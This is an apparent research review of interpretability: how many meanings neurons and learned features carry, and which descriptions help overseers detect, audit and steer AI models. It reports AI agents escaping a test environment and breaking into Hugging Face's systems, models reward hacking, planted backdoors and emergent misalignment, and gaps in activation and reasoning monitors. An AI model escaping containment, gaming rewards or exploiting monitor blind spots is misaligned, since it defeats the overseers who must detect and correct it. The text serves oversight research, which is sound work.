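Each backdoor had only two learned parts, which correspond to a neuron's input and output sides. The read vector determined how strongly the model responded to the trigger, and the write vector determined what the backdoor added to the residual stream. The researchers generated 16 texts for each vector and compared them with the 16 highest-scoring passages from a collection of 10 million. The table gives the average percentage of texts that named the trigger or the words it produced.

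| Vector and what the texts had to name | Generated texts | Corpus passages |
|---|---|---|
| Read vector, trigger word | 69% | 49% |
| Read vector, three-digit code | 0% | 5% |
| Write vector, output after a trigger word | 85% | 2% |
| Write vector, output after a code | 21% | 2% |

The figures for corpus passages in the two rows about trigger words come from half of those backdoors. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because a vector and its reverse describe a backdoor equally well and the researchers kept whichever gave the better answer. When they counted both directions of the read vector, 35% of the generated texts named the trigger word.

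None of the generated texts contained the right code, although about a quarter contained some number. This fits the failures on dictionary features, since an exact string of digits is another pattern that text about the right general subject doesn't reproduce.

The results are best for the write vectors, but not because the generated texts activated those vectors. The best of 16 generated texts had an average cosine of 0.066 with its write vector, about the same as corpus search reached for random directions (0.065) and less than it reached for the write vectors themselves (0.088). The generated texts that named the backdoor's output therefore activated the vector less than the corpus passages, which almost never named it.

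A possible explanation is that adding a write vector to the metamodel steers it towards the same words that the vector promotes in the original model. The generated texts would then reflect the vector's effects, even though the researchers trained the metamodel to find inputs that activate a direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues emphasize that anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it and measuring the activation. An auditor who relied on that check for these write vectors would have preferred the corpus passages and missed the backdoor's output.

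## How many unrelated things a single unit encodes

Narrow descriptions would do less harm if most units responded to only one kind of thing, because one strongly activating text would then give a reader a fair idea of the others. For several years most interpretability researchers believed that neurons typically respond to more than one kind of thing, but in the autumn of 2026 several groups argued that most neurons respond to only one.

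### The neuron for cats and cars

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, according to an early description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret either, according to Cammarata.

Superposition became the leading explanation for why a single neuron encodes several unrelated things. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features if it gave each feature its own neuron. If it used a different pair of neurons for each feature, it could represent 499,500, the number of possible pairs.

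Four neurons are enough to show how this works. They form six pairs, so they can represent six features. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 have an activation of 1 when an image shows a cat, neurons 1 and 3 when it shows a car, and neurons 1 and 4 when it shows a clock. Neuron 1 then responds to three unrelated things. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cats by computing

ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

where n₁ and n₂ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. The result is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car or a clock. But if neurons 3 and 4 stand for bridges, a picture of a cat on a bridge activates all four neurons, and the next layer would detect all six features at once. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the grouping arbitrary, since cats could just as well have shared a neuron with tulips.

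Ratings from 2023 seemed to confirm that neurons were hard to interpret. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers concluded on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. Many other researchers agreed and turned to sparse autoencoders. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes moving beyond single neurons as the consensus.

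### Changing the unit until one description fits

A sparse autoencoder deals with polysemanticity by replacing the neurons with dictionary features. In the example with four neurons, a successful autoencoder would learn six features, one for each pair of neurons, and each would need only one description.

The penalty that keeps most features at 0 can distort them. Suppose that a model adds a vector of length 1 to its activations whenever a text is about a river, and a second, at right angles to the first, whenever the river is the Severn. An autoencoder with one feature for each vector must activate both at 1 on a text about the Severn, so the penalty is 2. If its Severn feature instead points along the sum of the two vectors, that feature can rebuild the sum alone with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Training favours the smaller penalty, so the river feature stays at 0 on texts about the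 Severn. Researchers call this absorption. The description "rivers" then fits every text that activates the river feature, but a reader who relies on it will wrongly expect texts about the Severn to activate the feature too.

A related fault is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one river feature with separate ones for the Severn, the Danube and so on. The number of features found then depends partly on how many the researchers allowed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give splitting and absorption as reasons why learned features can be polysemantic. Neither is inevitable, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did not find them by default in the dictionaries they trained.

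People find learned features easier to recognize than neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments in which 560 participants took a version of Borowski and colleagues' two-choice test on units of the image network ResNet50. Half of the conditions used 80 neurons, and the other half used directions learned by matrix factorization, a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder. Participants did better with the learned directions, especially in the deepest layers. Removing a learned direction also lowered the network's score for the image more than removing a neuron did.

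One experiment controlled for a shortcut in this kind of test. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can reject a new image of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. The researchers therefore chose weakly activating images with the same mixture of subjects as the strongly activating ones.

The way they chose the directions still favored the learned units in the comparison. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned several directions from those images and kept the one that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the chosen direction might cover only cats. People would find that direction more coherent than the neuron, but explaining the whole neuron would also require the discarded directions.

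More worryingly, descriptions of features from networks with random weights can score as well as those from trained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomized models, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether marked words activate a feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

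This is possible because a random network still gives the same word a similar activation vector each time it appears. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that is active only on "bridge", which makes it easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random numbers, the scores fell nearly to chance. They also found a difference that did not show up in the scores, which was that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in trained models but stayed tied to one word or a few in random models. So a feature can have a single accurate description without representing anything that the network learned.

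Shabalin and Piotrowski instead checked whether the same features recur across training runs. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. If a transcoder finds features that the network really has, a second one trained from a different random start should find them too. With a dictionary of 32,000 features for one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 recurred in the second run. With a dictionary of a million, only about 22,000 recurred, slightly more than the layer's 20,480 neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative).

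Those two numbers are similar because many of the recurring features (78% in the small dictionary and 48% in the large one) were near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the Gemma models, such copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, so the features meant to replace the neurons seem to have reproduced much of what was already there.

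The remaining features can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The dictionary feature they picked was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, whereas the best neuron almost never was. They are unsure whether the original network represents these phrases as features or the transcoder creates them.

### Growth into neighbouring territory

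In October 2026, Cammarata went further and argued that the original evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 article that made the cat and car neuron famous, and so was also retracting an earlier claim.

The new interpretation of that neuron depends on looking at both of its poles. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of the essay, explains that the positive pole responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat, while the negative pole responds to round things. Older feature visualizations had obscured this because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the search added whiskers and fur. Flames and jets of water are good evidence for the new description because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars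 would have predicted them.

Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. In a network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. Superposition predicts instead that each neuron in a smaller network will encode more unrelated things.

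In a more extreme version of this test, Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at particular angles. This test shows less than it seems to, because curves and circles appear together in most photographs and superposition works only for features that rarely occur together. Even defenders of superposition should therefore expect little of it in such a layer.

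Cammarata estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about nine poles in ten do mainly one thing, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. Some 7% combine two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. These figures count poles rather than neurons, and a neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole.

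Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern and then also to similar ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result resembles Wittgenstein's account of games, in which neighbouring games are alike but nothing is common to all of them.

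A long enough chain of resemblances can join almost any two things, so a chain reconstructed afterwards is weak evidence. Following a neuron through training is a better test. If Cammarata is right, new responses should appear next to existing ones, while under superposition they could appear anywhere. Cammarata reports seeing the first pattern in every case examined.

Knowing why a neuron has several responses doesn't reduce the number of descriptions needed to cover them. Someone who knows only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". But recursive generalization, unlike superposition, gives that person a reason to look for related phrases before unrelated ones.

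### Strong activations and modes

Tigges and colleagues followed in November with measurements on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The first experiment measured how many activations the model needs. For each token, setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to 0 left 320 of 4,096 in each layer. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. If the weak activations contribute so little, a description of a neuron can perhaps ignore them, along with many of the texts that make the neuron look polysemantic.

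Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons used the result, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Dreyer and colleagues had grouped the responses of image neurons by their causes two years earlier, but Tigges and colleagues also considered the effects. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

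Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- In detection, a language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In simulation, a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron and put the predicted strong activations in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way.
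- In input synthesis, a model wrote texts from the description. Some activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results are much better than those of the 2023 descriptions, but a description could score this well and still omit one of a neuron's meanings. If half of the passages in a detection test activate a neuron, and a tenth of those concern a second topic that the description omits, the description will be wrong about only that tenth and will score 95%. Using random text for comparison makes the test even easier.

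Input synthesis, like every search for a maximum, overlooks weaker cases. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also wrote texts that activated features very strongly, and descriptions based on those texts missed most of the passages that activated the features more weakly. Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests because the predicted activations have to replace the neuron's own inside the network, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this limit and conclude that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it.

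### Small circuits and shared neurons

Another argument for neurons comes from circuits. If each feature were spread over a great many neurons, tracing even a simple behaviour would involve thousands of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure m is the difference between the scores it gives the two verbs. To test a circuit C, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

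faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all of the neurons fixed. If the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, the fixed model has no preference, and the circuit alone prefers it by 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also fixed the circuit and left the rest running, to check that the preference disappeared.

About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, came close to a perfect result on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier researchers had found that feature circuits were smaller, partly because they measured a layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are added together. Measuring the individual activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence made them as small as the feature circuits.

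Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

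The individual neurons fit the labels less well than the groups did. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the influential ones. Arora and colleagues concede that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A small circuit does not imply that each of its neurons has only one meaning. If every pair among 1,000 neurons encodes a different feature, each feature's circuit has only two neurons, but each neuron helps encode 999 features. To rule out such overlap, researchers have to look at what the same neurons do across many different texts.

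Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, recorded which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced each prediction across ten million passages. They linked neurons that were influential together unusually often and split the resulting graph into groups. One group consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing these six greatly changed the predictions for most passages ending in "an". The six layers contain 86,016 neurons in all, and removing all of them except the group and four neurons that are active almost everywhere changed the predictions very little.

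The larger group that includes these six neurons passed the tests on 20,339 passages, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This is strong evidence that the neurons do a single job as a group. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage. Across new passages, groups of this kind could account for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the remaining cases may involve computations that small groups of neurons don't perform, or groups that their method failed to find.

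There is also at least one clear case of neurons that mix meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found that one layer used three polysemantic neurons and had none dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did represent red alone, so the older remedy of combining neurons into features worked for this concept.

### More neurons in larger models

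The figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons had to remain active per token if each model's loss could rise by the same 2.9%. The table covers the dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
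|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model therefore requires accounting for about 20 times as many activations as with the smallest.

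Neither trend measures how many meanings a neuron has, because a larger model may need more neurons per token simply because it takes more features of the text into account, each with its own neuron. The share of neurons needed per token is more informative. If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons for each token, the average neuron is needed for about one token in five. A neuron devoted to Colorado or the *Titanic* could not be relevant that often. Many of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model keeps must therefore respond to something very common, to several things, or at levels well below their strongest responses.

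The share of active neurons kept in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied also depends on which neurons are counted as kept. They left untouched one expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the share is about 18% instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss.

Mixture-of-experts models can also make a neuron look more selective than it is, because the router determines which tokens the neuron receives. If the bridge unit sat in an expert that received texts about landscapes but not games, it would appear to respond only to rivers, even though its weights would also respond to cards. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity, without using the router, and found that neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of their apparent selectivity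 therefore came from the sorting of tokens. inneratom-ai did not repeat this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the effect there may be smaller. A description limited to the tokens a neuron receives is still accurate as long as the router keeps sending the neuron the same kinds of token.

### Counting the meanings of the bridge unit

Much of the disagreement between the 2023 and 2026 ratings may come from how researchers count the unrelated things a unit encodes. The bridge unit scores between 6 and 9 on six sentences about bridges over rivers, and 4 or 5 on three about the card game. In one of the two networks that could produce these scores, the unit also scores 5 on a sentence about a dental bridge. The counts below are for that network.

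| Rule for counting | Meanings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with activations of 6 or more | Rivers | 1 |
| Topics with any activation, original sentences | Rivers, cards | 2 |
| Topics with any activation, dental sentence added | Rivers, cards, teeth | 3 |
| Words that the unit anticipates | "Bridge" | 1 |

The unit is the same in every row. Cammarata describes a real neuron with the same ambiguity. It responds to the *Titanic*, and an automatic tool that looked only at the preceding text also assigned it several unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to appear. Shone and Dunlap count the concepts that a neuron adds to the output at one time, so they would also find only one in the bridge unit.

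The threshold has a large effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a unit's activating texts can be told apart from others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range. *Local vs distributed representations* notes that the rater who gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 in 2023 had seen examples from the whole range. The 2026 studies concentrate on strong activations, and the models and tools have changed too, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

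Cammarata accepts that the estimate depends on the activation threshold but thinks that weak activations mostly add related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

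Percentile thresholds also make the count depend on the data. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 sentences are about bridges over rivers and 20 are about the card game bridge, and that the unit's activation is higher on every river sentence than on any card sentence. The top 3% consists of 300 sentences, all about rivers. In a collection of the same size from a card players' forum, with 20 river sentences and 400 card sentences, the top 3% consists of 20 sentences about rivers and 280 about cards. The count rises from one topic to two, and the main topic changes from rivers to cards, although the unit's weights are the same. A threshold of 4.5, half the unit's maximum activation, would reveal both topics in either collection.

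This is why testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two essays on the forum LessWrong, asks which texts the results come from. The post proposes repeating the tests on nonsense, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, developers' instructions to a model, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Neurons that have one meaning on ordinary web pages may have others in these texts, and an explanation would be most valuable for unusual inputs.

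A neuron with several meanings can still be readable. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most important for a concept are consistently polysemantic, but that each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. The bridge unit also follows this pattern, with an activation of 8 indicating a river and 5 indicating cards. Describing both topics and their ranges would be more useful than deciding whether the unit counts as monosemantic.

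No independent group has yet tested the 90% estimate directly. inneratom-ai plans to do so by labelling neurons. To be comparable with earlier ratings, such a study would have to choose its texts and its rule for counting the unrelated things a unit encodes in advance, and report the count at several thresholds. For the bridge unit, it would report one topic at activations of 6 and above, and two at 4 and above.

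## What kind of description oversight needs

If researchers report a unit's topics at several thresholds, readers can choose the threshold that suits their purpose. People who oversee an AI system have at least four purposes, and each demands something different of a description:

- Flagging harmful activity as it happens requires few misses and few false alarms.
- Finding behaviour that nobody has thought to look for requires descriptions that cover a unit's rare responses.
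- Changing a model's behaviour requires knowledge of a unit's effects.
- Justifying a safety claim to an outsider requires evidence that the outsider can check.

Overseers can do some of this by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

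However, written reasoning may become a poorer guide. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into understanding networks completely and more into research that could help safety work within 18 months.

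### Flagging harm as it happens

Harmful passages are usually a tiny share of what a model processes, so most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. Let p be the share of passages that are harmful, r the share of harmful passages that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless passages that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are correct = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

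Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of harmful passages and 95% of harmless ones, and 1 passage in 1,000 is harmful. In a million passages, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, it could flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless passages. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues also reached 95% accuracy, but at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text. That result doesn't show that the neuron would make a good alarm.

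In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors in models whose weights are public. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings, so nobody had to label examples or train a detector. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

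The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. It calculates v · h + b from a layer's activations h and raises an alarm if the result is above 0. Researchers train v and b on passages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A probe is therefore also a unit, but researchers build it for a single job. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on any text about making bombs, and neuron B has an activation of 1 on any fiction. An overseer wants to catch real instructions and ignore novels.

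| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Probe: A − B − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a bomb | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thriller about a bomb-maker | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Romance novel | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Soup recipe | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Neuron A alone raises a false alarm on the thriller, while the probe flags only the instructions. But the probe would miss real instructions disguised as a story unless the labelled examples included some.

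Dictionary features also did worse than linear probes when Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Other researchers have found that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform dictionary features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, describes how the DeepMind team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can try to solve directly.

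Probes can also detect some kinds of misconduct by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect this signal in real time.

Overseers who have plenty of labelled examples can build a good detector without describing any neuron. Descriptions are more useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples of it yet. An overseer could then search the descriptions for a suitable neuron and use it as a detector until there are enough examples to train a probe.

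The best description for oversight is a varied set of real examples with their activations. A moderator looking for conversations about card games could set an alarm on the bridge unit. An alarm for any activation of 4 or more would also catch the six sentences about rivers, while an alarm for only 4 or 5 would catch the card sentences and nothing else in the collection. The moderator couldn't learn that range from the maximal input or from the unit's effect on the word "bridge". The examples should also include near misses, because in one of the two possible networks a sentence about a dental bridge would set off the narrower alarm too.

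### Turning activations into text

A neuron or a probe can warn only of the things that researchers have chosen it to detect. Anthropic has developed a more open-ended tool, which describes a model's whole activation vector at a given token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the vector, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between h and ĥ small. The researchers measure success as

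1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the first copy produced nonsense. This training gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether the text is true or even readable. But the text became more informative during training, and it revealed facts about users that the conversation only implied, such as their occupation.

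This approach doesn't describe units, so it avoids having to decide how many meanings a unit has. But it shares a weakness with the scores for automated descriptions: leaving out something rare or small barely lowers the score. If a model's representation of being under test accounts for 1% of the variation in its activations, a text that never mentions it scores only about 0.01 lower.

The texts also contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the text might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

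According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That standard is hard to meet when harmful passages are rare. Suppose a monitor's text wrongly mentions a harmful plan in 1% of harmless passages, and 1 passage in 1,000 is harmful. A million passages then produce 9,990 false alarms, so even if the monitor catches all 1,000 harmful passages, only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

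Requiring the same claim at two neighbouring tokens would reduce the false alarms to about 100 if the mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so whatever causes a mistake at one token may cause another at the next. Such a monitor is still useful for deciding which conversations a person or a slower system should examine.

### Finding what nobody has looked for

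People can build a detector only for behaviour they have thought of, and some of the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has imagined. To find it, an overseer has to read descriptions of many units and hope that something stands out, which works only if the descriptions mention rare responses.

If 1% of a unit's activations come from a dangerous use, 20 randomly chosen examples have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including none of them. An overseer would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. One odd example among 300 is easy to dismiss as noise, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three takes about 630. Reading 300 examples for each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B comes to about 133 million examples, which is too many for a person but feasible for a language model.

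Sampling by strength of activation can reduce the number of examples an overseer needs. Suppose the overseer sorts the unit's activations into ten bands, and the dangerous uses, 1% of all activations, fall in a band that holds 5% of them. They then make up a fifth of that band. With two examples from each band, 20 in all, the overseer has a 64% chance of missing the dangerous use, compared with 82% for 20 examples drawn at random from all activations. With 14 from each band, 140 in all, the chance of seeing it is over 95%. Sorting helps only if the dangerous use tends to produce activations of a particular strength.

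An overseer can also narrow the search to the units that have changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model, one given further training for some purpose, with the same neuron in the original. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws, which were backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to it.

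Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that work from the weights. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training. If so, descriptions of the original model's neurons remain useful after finetuning, and an auditor can focus on the neurons whose weights changed most. But comparing weights requires an earlier version of the model without the flaw, so it can't isolate a behaviour that the model learned in its original training.

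Texts produced from activations can suggest explanations an auditor would not have thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. It replied in Russian to one message that mentioned vodka, and still did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". The texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

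In a more systematic test, AI agents had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with the tool found the root cause more effectively than agents without it, and could succeed without access to the training data that had caused the problem, although prior work had needed that data.

Both this test and Shone and Dunlap's audits used flaws that researchers had planted. Planting a flaw is the only way to be sure of the right answer, but planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. A flaw planted by finetuning for a single purpose may leave a more concentrated trace in the weights than one that a model learns gradually from varied data.

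The effects view has an advantage for rare behaviour. If a neuron responds only to a trigger that appears once in a billion sentences, no text sample of practical size will include that trigger. But the neuron's output vector is in the weights, so an auditor can read it without seeing the trigger. De Schamphelaere and colleagues similarly recovered the outputs of planted backdoors through generated text.

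Reading output vectors can also miss a rare use of a unit, because that use may have the same effect as a common one. If the model used the bridge unit in a coded message about sabotaging a bridge, the unit would add the word "bridge" as usual. An auditor would have to find that use among the unit's inputs, and could record it most conveniently by describing each group of inputs separately. Existing methods such as PRISM can still miss the use if only a few texts contain it.

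### Changing what a model does

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons' output vectors for steering and found that they changed behaviour about as well as vectors trained for steering. The neurons compared better here than they did as detectors. This may be because adding a neuron's output vector directly reproduces the neuron's normal effect, whereas a detector built from a single neuron also responds to everything else that activates it.

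A unit that detects a behaviour well may have no power to change it. A linear probe, for example, may pick up a by-product of the behaviour rather than its cause. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models along a direction from an earlier experiment in which probes had successfully detected backdoored models. This worked no better than steering along random directions.

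A direction based on the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. No single change switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. One possible reason is that longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If steering gave each token a 1% chance of a serious error, a single-letter multiple-choice answer would avoid one 99% of the time, but a 300-token written answer would do so only about 5% of the time. Anyone who wants to use a unit to control a model should therefore test its effects on the kind of output the model will produce in use.

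Researchers can also use descriptions in words to control a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the text generated from the model's activations mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers replaced the text's references to rabbits, habits and carrots with mice, houses and cheese. They then used their second network to convert the original and edited texts into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations.

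With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the steering is too unreliable to serve as a safeguard.

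Engineers would benefit from knowing in advance which units will steer a model well. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner say that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer well. That fits the effects view, which is the right one for this task. Maximal inputs and lists of examples may help an engineer find a promising unit, but they don't show what happens when the engineer changes it.

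### Testing on unusual inputs

Most descriptions that score well are scored on ordinary text, but the inputs that worry overseers are often strange. testingthewaters raises this objection to the recent work on neurons, because people study the insides of networks partly to predict what a model will do in new situations. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

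testingthewaters would test descriptions on nonsense, malicious prompts, developers' instructions, and tokens or sequences known to make models behave strangely, such as "solidgoldmagikarp". To test descriptions on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, a researcher could invent a random system with hidden states, give the model a series of observations from it, and ask for the next one.

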